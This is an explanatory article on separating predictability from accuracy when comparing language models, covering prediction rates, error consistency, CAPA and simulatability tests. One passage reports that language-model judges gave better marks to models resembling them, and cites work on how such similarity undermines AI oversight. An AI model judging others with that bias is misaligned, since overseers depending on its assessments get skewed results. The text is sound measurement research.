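# Separating predictability from accuracy when comparing language models

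## How can a model look predictable only because it is usually right?

A large language model is a program, built from large amounts of text, that answers text a user gives it. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key listing the answers the benchmark's makers count as correct. A model's accuracy is the share of questions on which its answer matches the key. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 MMLU questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones.

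A predictor is any person, program or model that states in advance what a given model will answer, and its prediction rate is the share of questions for which it correctly predicts the model's answer. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right, anyone with the answer key can predict those 95 answers without having seen the model answer anything. A high prediction rate may therefore carry no information about the model beyond its accuracy, and comparing the prediction rates of a strong model and a weak one can simply measure their difference in accuracy again.

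A model may not give the same answer twice. It builds its reply piece by piece, drawing each piece from a list of candidates with different probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often it draws something other than the most likely candidate. At temperature zero the answers should repeat, but in practice they don't always. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work with tools such as a web browser) five times on each task. They set the temperature to zero wherever the provider offered the setting, and outcomes still varied from run to run. They point to causes such as rounding in floating-point arithmetic and the number of other requests a server is handling. So "the model's answer" always means its answer in one particular sample, and a predictor can be wrong simply because the model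 happened to produce a different answer in that sample.

### Three meanings of "predictable"

Researchers use the word for at least three things, and a model that is predictable in one sense may not be in another.

In one sense, a model is predictable if somebody can name its answer. Work on explaining models calls this simulatability, meaning how well an observer can predict a model's outputs, usually with the help of an explanation. In the protocol of *ConSim* (2025), the predictor reads a description of the task, studies examples of the model's outputs, sometimes with explanations, and then predicts the outputs on new examples without explanations. The score is the prediction rate, which is simply the share of correct guesses. The predictor can also be the model itself, as in a task from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) where a model has to state the first, second or third word of its own answer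 before giving it.

Predicting whether a model will be right doesn't require predicting its answer. A teacher may be quite sure that a pupil will get a long division wrong without knowing what number the pupil will write down. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) contains a typical prompt, which shows the predictor a question and asks whether a named model will respond correctly, yes or no. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) formally distinguishes the "base problem" of producing an output from the "alt problem" of estimating whether that output will be valid. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly still, to mean whether an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) follows the same usage.

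Most authors call a model consistent if it gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Measuring this requires repeated runs but no predictor. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average over tasks. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Because the formula uses only success and failure, an agent that fails in a new way every time also scores 1, even though it never repeats an answer.

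A model's consistency limits how often a predictor can name its answer correctly. If a model gives its most common answer in seven samples out of ten, a predictor that names a single answer can be right at most 70% of the time on that question over many samples. But a consistent model may still be hard to predict, because it may give the same odd wrong answer every time, and nobody would guess that answer without having seen it before.

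*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) sets out to measure, with a questionnaire scale, how well users feel they can predict a system. That feeling is different from all of the above and may or may not go with a good prediction rate.

### The answer key as a predictor

The answer-key baseline predicts that the model will answer every question correctly. Its prediction is right exactly when the model is right, so its prediction rate equals the model's accuracy on every question. If the model answers a question correctly in eight samples out of ten, the baseline's prediction is right for those same eight.

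This baseline requires the correct answers, which, as *100 instances is all you need* (2024) notes, are not available in practical use, since otherwise there would be no need to query the model. It is still useful for comparison. It uses no information about the model under study, so a real predictor that only matches it has given no evidence of knowing anything about that model. A predictor that knows the subject well enough to work out the answers can come close to the baseline without an answer key. For this reason, Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, picked test questions on which the predictor and the model disagree about the correct answer.

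Forecasts of success have the same weakness. A forecaster who always predicts that the model will be right is correct as often as the model is. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* shows that a constant forecast of success is flawless for a system whose outputs are always valid, as is a constant forecast of failure for one whose outputs never are. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) do not rank models on forecast quality alone in *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for such forecasts, because a model that always fails would come top.

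High accuracy also raises the lowest consistency score an agent can get. The average of (2p − 1)² over tasks can never fall below (2a − 1)², where a is the agent's average success rate, because the average of squares is never less than the square of the average. This minimum is 0.04 for an agent with a success rate of 0.60 and 0.64 for one with a success rate of 0.90. So a very accurate agent cannot score low, even though Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. A mediocre agent can still score a perfect 1 by always solving the same tasks.

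### Splitting the prediction rate

The remedy for the prediction rate is to count hits separately on the questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Suppose a benchmark has N questions and the model answers a share a of them correctly. The predictor names a share c of those correct answers. Of the wrong answers it names a share w exactly, and w is the prediction rate on errors. The hits then number c × aN among the correct answers and w × (1 − a)N among the wrong ones. Add them, divide by N, and the result is

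prediction rate = a × c + (1 − a) × w

If a model's answers vary between samples, each sample counts separately, so a question the model gets right only some of the time contributes to both terms. The answer-key baseline has c = 1 and w = 0, so the terms sum to a, as expected.

Two invented models, each with its own predictor, answer 1,000 questions. Model A has an accuracy of 0.60, and its predictor has c = 0.90 and w = 0.55. Model B has an accuracy of 0.90, and its predictor has c = 0.98 and w = 0.10.

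| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers by the model | 600 | 900 |
| Hits among the correct answers | 540 | 882 |
| Wrong answers by the model | 400 | 100 |
| Hits among the wrong answers | 220 | 10 |
| All hits | 760 | 892 |
| Prediction rate | 0.76 | 0.892 |
| Prediction rate of the answer-key baseline | 0.60 | 0.90 |

By the plain rate, B is more predictable than A by 13 points. But A's predictor correctly predicts the exact wrong answer for more than half of A's errors, while B's predictor misses nine out of ten of B's errors. B's predictor would even have scored slightly higher if it had ignored all information about B and predicted the correct answer to every question.

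The prediction rate minus the accuracy is (1 − a) × w − a × (1 − c), so a predictor beats the answer key only when the errors it correctly predicts outnumber the correct answers it misses. A's predictor beats the key because it predicts 220 errors and misses 60 correct answers, while B's falls short because it predicts 10 errors and misses 18 correct answers.

Accuracy alone can produce a gap in prediction rate between two models. Suppose that, for both models, predictors correctly predict 95% of the correct answers (c = 0.95) and 20% of the wrong ones (w = 0.20). A model with an accuracy of 0.60 then has a prediction rate of 0.65, and one with an accuracy of 0.90 has a rate of 0.875. The rates differ only because the second model answers correctly more often. Each additional percentage point of accuracy adds c − w points to the prediction rate, here 0.75 points, so the rate rises with accuracy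 whenever correct answers are easier to predict than wrong ones.

As errors become rarer, predicting them well also has less effect on the plain rate. If B's predictor improved its w from 0.10 to 0.55, the level reached for model A, B's prediction rate would rise only from 0.892 to 0.937. For a model with an accuracy of 0.99, predicting every error instead of none would raise the rate by only one percentage point. At that accuracy, 1,000 questions would contain ten errors, and an estimate of w from ten cases is nearly useless.

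Someone who guesses at random among four options hits a quarter of the time whether the model is right or wrong, so c and w are both 0.25. Despite its 892 hits, B's predictor does worse than that on B's errors, at 0.10. This is because it nearly always names the correct answer, which is always a miss when B is wrong.

Published studies often give only the overall prediction rate and the accuracy, but these are enough to calculate a lower bound on w. Since c cannot exceed 1, w must be at least (prediction rate − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy). This bound is 0.40 for model A, somewhat below the true 0.55, and negative for model B, which makes it uninformative. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a test with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs from text classifiers, where always naming the correct label scores 0.5. In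 one condition, the language models used as predictors saw the task description and the class names but no explanations and none of the classifier's outputs. They still scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and a score of 0.7 requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors.

That finding is also a reason for caution about w. A predictor can foresee a good part of a model's errors, and beat the key by a wide margin, without any information specific to the model, because some wrong answers are popular. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both erred on the MMLU questions, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. A value like A's 0.55 is evidence that the errors have a pattern, but it doesn't show whether the pattern is specific to A or common to language models generally.

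Reporting w alone can also mislead. A predictor that always picks the most tempting wrong option might reach a w of 0.60 on model B, but its c would be zero and it would correctly predict only 60 of 1,000 answers. Reporting a, c and w together removes the incentive to predict this way.

### When the plain rate is the right figure

The plain prediction rate is the right measure for someone who only wants to know what the model will say. A company that wants to replace an expensive model with a cheap program giving the same outputs cares that the program matches 892 replies in 1,000, regardless of how many of the 892 were correct. For this user B really is more predictable than A, and a correction for accuracy would hide that useful fact. The rate does have to come from a predictor that works without the answer key, and from questions like those the user will ask.

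The overall rate is unsuitable when the purpose is to anticipate failures. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but is known to fail often at night, so a human can take over after dark. The other performs better overall but fails at random, so the driver never knows when to intervene. They judge the weaker system safer, but a single overall rate could easily favour the stronger one because its many successes are easy to foresee. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person checks its output, and still be unacceptable as an autonomous system.

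Comparing models is the other use for which the plain rate is unfit, since it credits the more accurate model with a predictability that the key alone supplies. (Agreement between two models suffers from the same inflation: as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out, two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions by chance.)

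A forecast can succeed while depending very little on the particular model, as an experiment in *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) shows. The experiment measured rates of behaviour under different conditions, rather than single answers, for twelve model configurations, including recent frontier models. On the capability evaluation, the average of the other models' measured rates had a correlation of 0.83 with the variation in a model's own rates. The model's forecast of itself, made with access to the exact test questions, had a correlation of 0.43. After allowing for measurement noise, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation on capability was specific to the individual model, because largely the same subjects are hard for different models. On evaluations of whether agents keep to a policy, the specific share reached about 97%. They use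 these shares to rank evaluations and don't treat them as exact quantities, since the shares depend on which models are in the pool. Benchmark questions with an answer key are at the low end of this ranking, where a forecaster can do very well after learning almost nothing about the particular model.

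## How can agreement be corrected for accuracy?

To correct for accuracy, researchers compare the agreement between two systems with the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce. They use Cohen's kappa, published in 1960, which measures how far two people who sort the same items into categories agree beyond chance. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) applied kappa to lists of right and wrong answers to compare image-recognition networks with people, and they called the result error consistency.

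The calculation starts by marking each system's answer to every question as right or wrong. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of questions on which both systems are right or both are wrong. Next, imagine two systems with the same accuracies, p1 and p2, whose errors fall on questions at random and independently of each other. They would both be right on a share p1 × p2 of the questions and both be wrong on a share (1 − p1) × (1 − p2), so the expected agreement is

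c_exp = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

This is 0.82 for two systems with 90% accuracy and 0.52 for two with 60%. The last step takes the excess of observed over expected agreement and divides it by the room left above the expected agreement:

error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A score of 0 means that the systems agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. A negative score means that they tend to err on different questions. Two systems that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of questions if they were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, they score 0.50. Two systems that are each 60% accurate need to agree on only 76% for the same score.

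Geirhos and colleagues admit that the name is a little imprecise, because the measure also counts shared correct answers. They kept it because the few errors that accurate systems make are the most informative cases.

### Counting different wrong answers as disagreement

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer a system gave. If two models err on the same 100 questions and are right on all the others, they score 1, even if they never choose the same wrong option. The measure therefore omits information needed to predict which answer a model will give.

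Goel and colleagues designed CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, to fix this. It keeps the formula and redefines both quantities in it. A language model assigns a probability to each option of a multiple-choice question. If each of two models drew its answer from its own probabilities, they would both pick option o with probability p1(o) × p2(o). Adding these products over the options gives the chance that the two answers are the same, and averaging over questions gives the observed agreement:

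c_obs = average over questions of the sum of p1(o) × p2(o)

For the expected agreement, let m1 and m2 be the average probabilities that the two models put on the correct option. The imaginary independent models put m1 and m2 on the correct option of every question and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. With k options per question, this gives

c_exp = m1 × m2 + (1 − m1) × (1 − m2) / (k − 1)

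CAPA is then (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), as before. When only the final answers are known, each chosen option gets probability 1, and m1 and m2 are the two models' accuracies. With two options there is only one wrong answer, so this version of CAPA equals error consistency. For free-text answers that must match a reference exactly, Goel and colleagues drop the second term of the expected agreement, because two independent models would almost never give the same wrong answer.

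Using the models' probabilities instead of only their preferred answers can change the score a great deal. In an example from the CAPA paper's appendix, two models answer two questions with two options each. One model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on the two questions, the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6, and the first option is correct only on the first question. The models prefer the same option both times, so their error consistency is 1. Answers drawn from the probabilities would match only 61% of the time, and CAPA is 0.21.

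This makes sense if users receive sampled answers, but it also means that a model's confidence can change the score even when its most probable answers stay the same. Comparing the first of these models with itself gives a CAPA of 0.49, because two answers sampled from an uncertain model can differ. If the model put all its probability on the options it already rates most probable, the same comparison would give 1. Goel and colleagues found that the probabilities of base models matched their accuracy well, while models further trained to follow instructions were overconfident. A difference in CAPA between these two kinds of model may therefore come partly from confidence. The version that uses final answers is better for predicting one printed answer, and the examples below all use it.

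### The same score at two levels of accuracy

Suppose two pairs of models answer four-option questions. Both models in the first pair are 90% accurate, and they give the same answer on 86% of questions. Both models in the second pair are 60% accurate, and they give the same answer on 56%.

| | Two models at 90% | Two models at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected: both right | 0.810 | 0.360 |
| Expected: same wrong option | 0.003 | 0.053 |
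| Expected agreement | 0.813 | 0.413 |
| Observed agreement | 0.860 | 0.560 |
| Excess | 0.047 | 0.147 |
| Room left | 0.187 | 0.587 |
| CAPA | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The raw agreement differs by 30 points between the two pairs, but the corrected score is 0.25 for both. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that when two systems have equal accuracies, Cohen's kappa equals the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other if it gave the rest independently. The same algebra works with CAPA's expected agreement. A model that copied a quarter of the other's answers and gave the rest independently would agree with it on 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.813 = 0.86 of the questions in the first pair, and on 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.413 = 0.56 in the second. Similar training data could have the same effect without any copying.

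Two pairs of models can have equal CAPA even when errors are easier to predict in one pair than in the other. Suppose we use one model in each pair to predict the other. Under the copying model, the predictor picks the same wrong option on 27.5% of the other model's errors in the 90% pair and 35% in the 60% pair. The rate is lower in the 90% pair because a more accurate predictor rarely errs when it isn't copying, so it rarely matches a wrong answer by chance.

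Error consistency can also differ widely when CAPA is the same. Over 1,000 questions, the 90% pair gives 860 identical answers. If 830 of these are correct and 30 are wrong, error consistency is 0.22. If all 860 are correct and the models choose different wrong options on another 60 questions, error consistency is 0.56. CAPA is 0.25 in both cases.

This kind of formula corrects for accuracy only if the expected agreement depends on accuracy. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, use the same formula for a different purpose. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something with a specified property and then judge whether the result had it. Their chance level depends on the test format, for example one half for a yes-or-no judgement and 1/K for a choice among K options. This suits a test with no answer key, but on a four-option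 benchmark it would give two unrelated models with 90% accuracy a score of 0.75, and two with 60% accuracy a score of 0.22. Ordinary Cohen's kappa on the option letters gives the same misleading figures when the answers are spread evenly over the letters. Goel and colleagues rejected kappa partly because it doesn't adjust for accuracy.

### Two simpler corrections

An older method divides disagreement by the error rate, because a less accurate model has more opportunity to disagree. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, used it to compare image classifiers trained from different random starting points. They divided the share of images that two networks labelled differently by 1 − a, where a is the accuracy of one of the networks.

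For the two pairs in the table, this ratio is 0.14 / 0.10 = 1.4 and 0.44 / 0.40 = 1.1, so it differs between two pairs that CAPA scores the same. For independent models, the ratio depends on accuracy. With four options, two independent models of accuracy a have a ratio of (2 + 4a) / 3, which is 1.47 at 60% accuracy and 1.87 at 90%. This makes the ratio hard to interpret on its own, so Fort and colleagues plotted it against accuracy, together with a curve for networks whose errors are random.

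The ratio of disagreement to error rate can mislead. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), image networks whose training differed in every respect had an error rate of 67.9% and disagreed on 69.5% of the images, a ratio of 1.02. Networks that differed only in their random starting point had a ratio of 0.87. A ratio near 1 does not show that networks are independent. With 100 possible labels, independent networks with the first group's accuracy would disagree on about 89% of images. Putting the published averages into CAPA's formula gives about 0.22 for the first group and 0.33 for the second, so the networks in both groups agreed well beyond chance.

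When the comparison is between a predictor and a model, the simplest correction is the gain over the key:

gain over the key = (prediction rate − a) / (1 − a)

Here, a is the model's accuracy. A gain of 0 means the predictor does as well as the answer-key baseline, and a gain of 1 means it predicts every one of the model's answers. Model A from the earlier example has a gain of (0.76 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.40, and model B has a gain of (0.892 − 0.90) / 0.10 = −0.08. A therefore ranks above B by gain, although B was ahead by 13 points on plain prediction rate.

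This is the same expression that earlier gave a lower bound on w, the prediction rate on errors. As a score, however, it mixes two things. Substituting a × c + (1 − a) × w for the prediction rate gives

gain over the key = w − a × (1 − c) / (1 − a)

The term 1 − c is the false alarm rate, the share of the model's correct answers for which the predictor named a wrong one. The formula gives 0.55 − 0.15 for model A and 0.10 − 0.18 for model B. The false alarm rate is multiplied by a / (1 − a), which is 1.5 at an accuracy of 60%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. So a predictor with w = 0.55 and c = 0.95 has a gain of 0.475 on a 60% model, 0.10 on a 90% model and −4.4 on a 99% model, even though w and c are the same each time. To reach a gain of zero on the 99% model with the same w, it would have to name more than 99.4% of the correct answers.

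The gain over the key therefore measures how much a predictor adds in practice for someone who already has the correct answers. It is a poor way to compare how predictable the errors of a strong and a weak model are, because the penalty for false alarms grows with the model's accuracy.

A predictor with a negative gain can still have some information about the model. Suppose that whenever B's predictor missed one of B's errors, it had predicted the correct answer. Its predictions would then match the answer key on 972 of 1,000 questions. An unrelated system with that accuracy would match B's answers on 87.6% of four-option questions. The predictor matched 89.2%, which gives a CAPA of 0.13, so it did have some information about B.

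### When the two accuracies differ

Error consistency can be rewritten in a way that shows what accuracy still does to it. Let r be the share of questions that both systems get right. The share that both get wrong is then 1 − p1 − p2 + r, so the observed agreement is 1 − p1 − p2 + 2r. The expected agreement is the same expression with p1 × p2 in place of r. Subtracting leaves 2 × (r − p1 × p2), and so

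error consistency = 2 × (r − p1 × p2) / (p1 × (1 − p2) + p2 × (1 − p1))

If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then r − p1 × p2 is the covariance of the two systems' marks, a standard measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. Error consistency divides this covariance by a number that depends only on the two accuracies. When the accuracies are equal, the result is the correlation coefficient.

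When two models differ in accuracy, the difference limits how often they can agree. If one model is right on 90% of questions and another on 60%, the first must be right and the second wrong on at least 30% of all questions, so they can agree on at most 70%. Geirhos and colleagues give the general limit as 1 − |p1 − p2|, where p1 and p2 are the two accuracies. With four answer options, independent models with accuracies of 90% and 60% would agree on about 55.3% of questions, so the highest possible CAPA is (0.70 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.33. The highest possible error consistency is about 0.29. A CAPA of 0.30 is therefore close to the maximum for this pair but modest for two 60% models.

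The cap is easy to overlook. To justify using each model's own accuracy rather than the average of the two, Goel and colleagues imagine models with accuracies of 20% and 80% that agree half the time on a two-option task. Such a pair can agree on 40% at most. (Their argument still works with 40%.)

Differences in accuracy also limited error consistency in the original 2020 results. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, Geirhos and colleagues found an average error consistency of 0.331 between people and only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used image network. ResNet-50 identified the shape in 18% of the pictures, while the ten people averaged about 78%. With those accuracies, error consistency can't exceed about 0.12, so no network with ResNet-50's accuracy could have come near 0.331, whichever pictures it got right. ResNet-50's low accuracy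 is a real difference from people, but comparing the accuracies already shows that difference.

The cap also limits the scores of models that are more accurate than people. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 vision models on 80 silhouettes of objects and compared their errors with those of ten people. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the error consistency that the people had with one another. Athreya and Malladi argue that the measure doesn't produce this gap, because error consistency is a chance-corrected covariance that accuracy doesn't determine. But accuracy does limit the highest possible score, so a model that is right 95% of the time can't score above about 0.27 against a person who is right 75% of the time. Some of the gap may therefore come from the models being better at the task, and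 working out how much would require the cap for each pair of model and person. Klein and colleagues warn that a model can look less human because it is more accurate.

CAPA has the same weakness in practice. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' free-text answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult problems in 14 fields. The judges had no answer key, and they gave better marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and CAPA. Since weak models were bound to have a lower CAPA with strong judges, the researchers repeated the analysis with accuracy held constant. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The judges' preference for similar models remained, but CAPA alone had not removed the influence of accuracy.

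The score also becomes harder to interpret as the share of answers copied, because Klein and colleagues' general formula multiplies that share by a factor that depends on the accuracies and on who copies from whom. At the maximum error consistency of 0.29, the 90% model could have copied a quarter of its answers from the 60% model, or the 60% model could have copied two thirds of its answers from the 90% model. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing questions on which the reference system is right exactly half the time, since the factor is then 1 and the score equals the share copied from the reference. This makes the score easier to interpret but doesn't remove the cap, which is only 0.20 for a 90% model against a 50% reference.

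The safest course is to compare models with similar accuracies. Goel and colleagues did this by sorting 130 models into five accuracy bands before reporting that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

### When there are few errors

If exactly one of the two systems makes no errors, error consistency is 0. If neither makes any, it is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Near these extremes, a single question can change the score substantially. On 1,000 questions, one additional shared error raises error consistency by about 0.01 for two models with 90% accuracy and by about 0.10 for two models with 99% accuracy.

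For years researchers published error consistency without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues show how to calculate one by bootstrapping. From a set of N questions, they draw N at random, allowing repeats, and compute the score on the drawn questions. They repeat this many times, and the middle 95% of the scores form a confidence interval. They say the method should in principle also work for variants such as CAPA.

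They then simulated pairs of systems with equal accuracies and a true error consistency of 0.5. With 400 questions, the interval was still about 0.2 wide, about as large as the difference between people and machines reported in earlier work. The interval was wider for systems near perfect accuracy. For those systems, estimates from few questions were also too low on average, because in some random draws one system made no errors, which gives a score of 0.

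The same method showed that the exact order of models in published rankings is uncertain. When Klein and colleagues recalculated how closely 52 image models matched people, the intervals of neighbouring models in the ranking always overlapped. The results still supported the conclusion that people resemble each other more than models resemble people. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of how brain-like image models are, the intervals were so wide that any model ranked second to tenth could have been second. Klein and colleagues had to estimate the models' accuracies for that ranking because nobody had stored the individual answers.

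They advise using at least 1,000 questions and aiming for an accuracy of about 75%, and never above 90%. This rules out many familiar benchmarks for comparing strong models. Mancoridis and Hitzig, for example, describe MMLU as saturated because the best models already score near the top. Adding harder questions helps more than adding easy ones, since the score depends on errors and models make more of them on harder questions. The silhouette test by Athreya and Malladi used far fewer questions than advised. Averaging over ten people makes the human results more stable, but each model still answered only 80 items. Athreya and Malladi treat their best model, Claude Opus 4.6, as equal to people and not better, because its interval includes the human level.

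### What counts as chance

CAPA calculates expected agreement as if all wrong options were equally attractive. Kim and colleagues found 60% agreement on wrong options on MMLU, where CAPA would expect a third, which suggests that some wrong options are much more tempting than others. Suppose two models err independently of each other but choose the same option 60% of the time when both err. Their CAPA would be 0.01 if both had 90% accuracy and 0.07 if both had 60%. The assumption therefore inflates the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones, so on its own it would not make capable models look more alike than weak ones.

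Replacing one third with 0.60 in the expected agreement would reduce the scores in the table from 0.25 to 0.24 for the 90% pair and 0.19 for the 60% pair. But the 0.60 comes from real pairs of models, so it already includes some of the similarity CAPA is supposed to measure. Whether to remove that similarity depends on the purpose. Someone worried that two models will fail in the same way should count a shared tendency to choose tempting options as similarity, while someone who wants to know what is peculiar to one model should remove it. For tasks with fixed categories, Goel and colleagues suggest replacing the even spread with how often each model uses each category. That isn't possible for multiple-choice questions, because option B on one question is unrelated to option B on the next.

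Error consistency and CAPA also assume that independent systems err on random questions, as if all questions were equally hard. Suppose two models never err on 800 easy questions and have an even chance of being right on each of 200 hard ones, with nothing else in common. Each has an accuracy of 90%. On average, both will be right on 850 questions and both wrong on 50, which gives an error consistency of 0.44. If their wrong answers fall evenly on the three wrong options, their CAPA is 0.29, higher than that of the 90% pair in the table. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence that two systems work in the same way. A score of 0.25 is more informative about a particular pair if other pairs with the same accuracies score close to 0 on the same questions.

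## How can a predictor be stopped from simply solving the task?

Researchers usually run simulatability tests to find out whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's outputs. But an observer who is good at the task can score well without using the explanation, by answering each question and assuming the model got it right.

### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) offers an early remedy. In the study, 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics predicted the outputs of two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative with 81% accuracy, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year with 83% accuracy. Hase and Bansal chose the test questions so that each network was right on half of them, with both classes equally represented. On such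 a test, the answer-key baseline scores only 0.5, as does always naming the same class.

In one version of the test, participants studied 16 examples of a network's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. They predicted about 70% of the outputs correctly before seeing any explanations, and most of the five kinds of explanation made no clear difference. One exception was LIME, which estimates how much each feature of an input contributed to the output. It raised the prediction rate on the income data by 11 percentage points.

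When a model is right on half of the test questions, the split into correct and wrong answers simplifies to

prediction rate = (c + w) / 2

where c and w are again the shares of the model's correct and wrong answers that the predictor names. Suppose the predictor just solves each question, and there are only two options. Then c is its accuracy on the questions the model got right, and w is its error rate on the questions the model got wrong. If its errors have nothing to do with the model's, it is equally accurate on both halves, and the prediction rate is 0.5 however good or bad a solver it is.

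The result is different if the predictor and the model tend to get the same questions wrong. A solver that is right on 95% of the questions the model got right, but on only 55% of those it got wrong, has c = 0.95 and w = 0.45. It scores 0.70 without using any information about the model.

### When the solver and the model err alike

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They studied six text classifiers, each trained for a different dataset. The datasets contain film reviews (IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes), news articles (AG News), biographies labelled by occupation (BIOS), and short texts labelled by emotion (Emotion and GoEmotions). Four language models served as predictors: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B.

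For each run, the researchers selected 40 texts, half of which the classifier had labelled wrongly. They set aside 20 as examples and tested the predictor on the other 20. They ran each setting 50 times and pooled the runs in groups of five, so each score is based on 100 predictions. In the simplest condition, the predictor saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes. Other conditions added the examples with the classifier's outputs, or explanations, or both. The explanations either listed the words that influenced a decision, justified the decision in prose, or described concepts that the classifier seemed to use internally.

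The condition mentioned earlier gave predictors the least information, with none of the classifier's outputs. They still scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors there. They can only have reached the same wrong labels by reading the texts themselves.

On IMDB, by contrast, balancing worked as intended. In the barest condition, all four predictors matched the correct label more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time. They were also solving the task here, but this didn't help them predict the classifier's answers because they didn't share its errors.

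The choice of texts may explain some of the difference. BIOS and GoEmotions have 28 classes each, and Poché and colleagues reduced them to groups of three that the classifier often confused, such as anger, annoyance and neutral. Another system is likely to confuse these as well. Some of the classifier's "errors" may also be reasonable readings of texts with doubtful labels, because collecting a model's errors also collects mistakes in the answer key. On those texts, a sensible predictor would agree with the classifier rather than the key.

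Explanations made little difference. For Qwen, Gemma and Phi, concept descriptions generally raised the score by one to three points, and prose justifications did not reliably improve it. Llama did worse with most explanations than without them. The predictors gave the same answer 77% to 90% of the time, whatever information they had.

The quality of the explanations hardly seemed to matter either. In one group of biographies, one method gave words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for "dentist", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. The average score was 0.712 with both. Telling the predictor to reproduce the classifier's output even when it disagreed with that output generally lowered the scores.

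Poché and colleagues conclude that the predictors relied mostly on prior knowledge of the task, but they don't claim that the predictors ignored the explanations entirely. The gains were clearest on GoEmotions, where solving the task directly was hardest. The predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so larger models may make better use of explanations. Larger models may also solve the task better, and how that affects the score depends on whether they still share the classifier's errors.

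One way to keep a predictor from gaining by solving the task is to choose questions based on the predictor's own answers instead of the answer key. Hase and Potts did this by testing on questions where the predictor and the model disagreed about the correct answer. A predictor that gives its own answer to these questions scores zero. But if there are only two options, a predictor that knows how the questions were chosen can name the opposite of its own answer and score 1. Using equal numbers of questions where the two agree and disagree prevents both strategies from working, since each then scores 0.5.

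### Hiding the names of the classes

Another way to block the shortcut is to hide what the answers mean. The *ConSim* protocol does this by replacing class names such as "surgeon" and "dentist" with "Class_0" and "Class_1". A predictor that recognises a surgeon's biography must still work out the matching code from the examples and the explanations. Without either, it should score no better than chance.

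Replacing class names with codes such as Class_0 rewards explanations that reveal what the codes mean. Poché and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a deliberately empty explanation, which describes each class by its own name. When the class names are visible, this explanation only matches "surgeon" with "surgeon", and it improved the average score by 0.002. When the names are hidden, it reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon", so the predictor can go back to solving the task. The empty explanation then scored 0.138 above no explanation and 0.022 above the best real method.

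Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve this, because a word like "surgical" reveals the code just as well. Poché and colleagues recommend including the empty explanation in every such test as a baseline for real methods. They also recommend oversampling the model's errors and using new or difficult tasks that the predictor can't easily solve from prior knowledge.

An explanation can also reveal the answer to a particular question. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) addressed this in an early test where the predictor saw an explanation of the same output it had to predict. The paper counted an explanation as leaking if a predictor could name the model's output from the explanation alone. Explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. To keep leaking cases from dominating the score, the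 paper measured how much explanations improved prediction separately for leaking and non-leaking cases, then averaged the two results with equal weight. But if 97% of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the remaining 3%, so the dataset must be large.

### Subtracting what the predictor could do without the explanation

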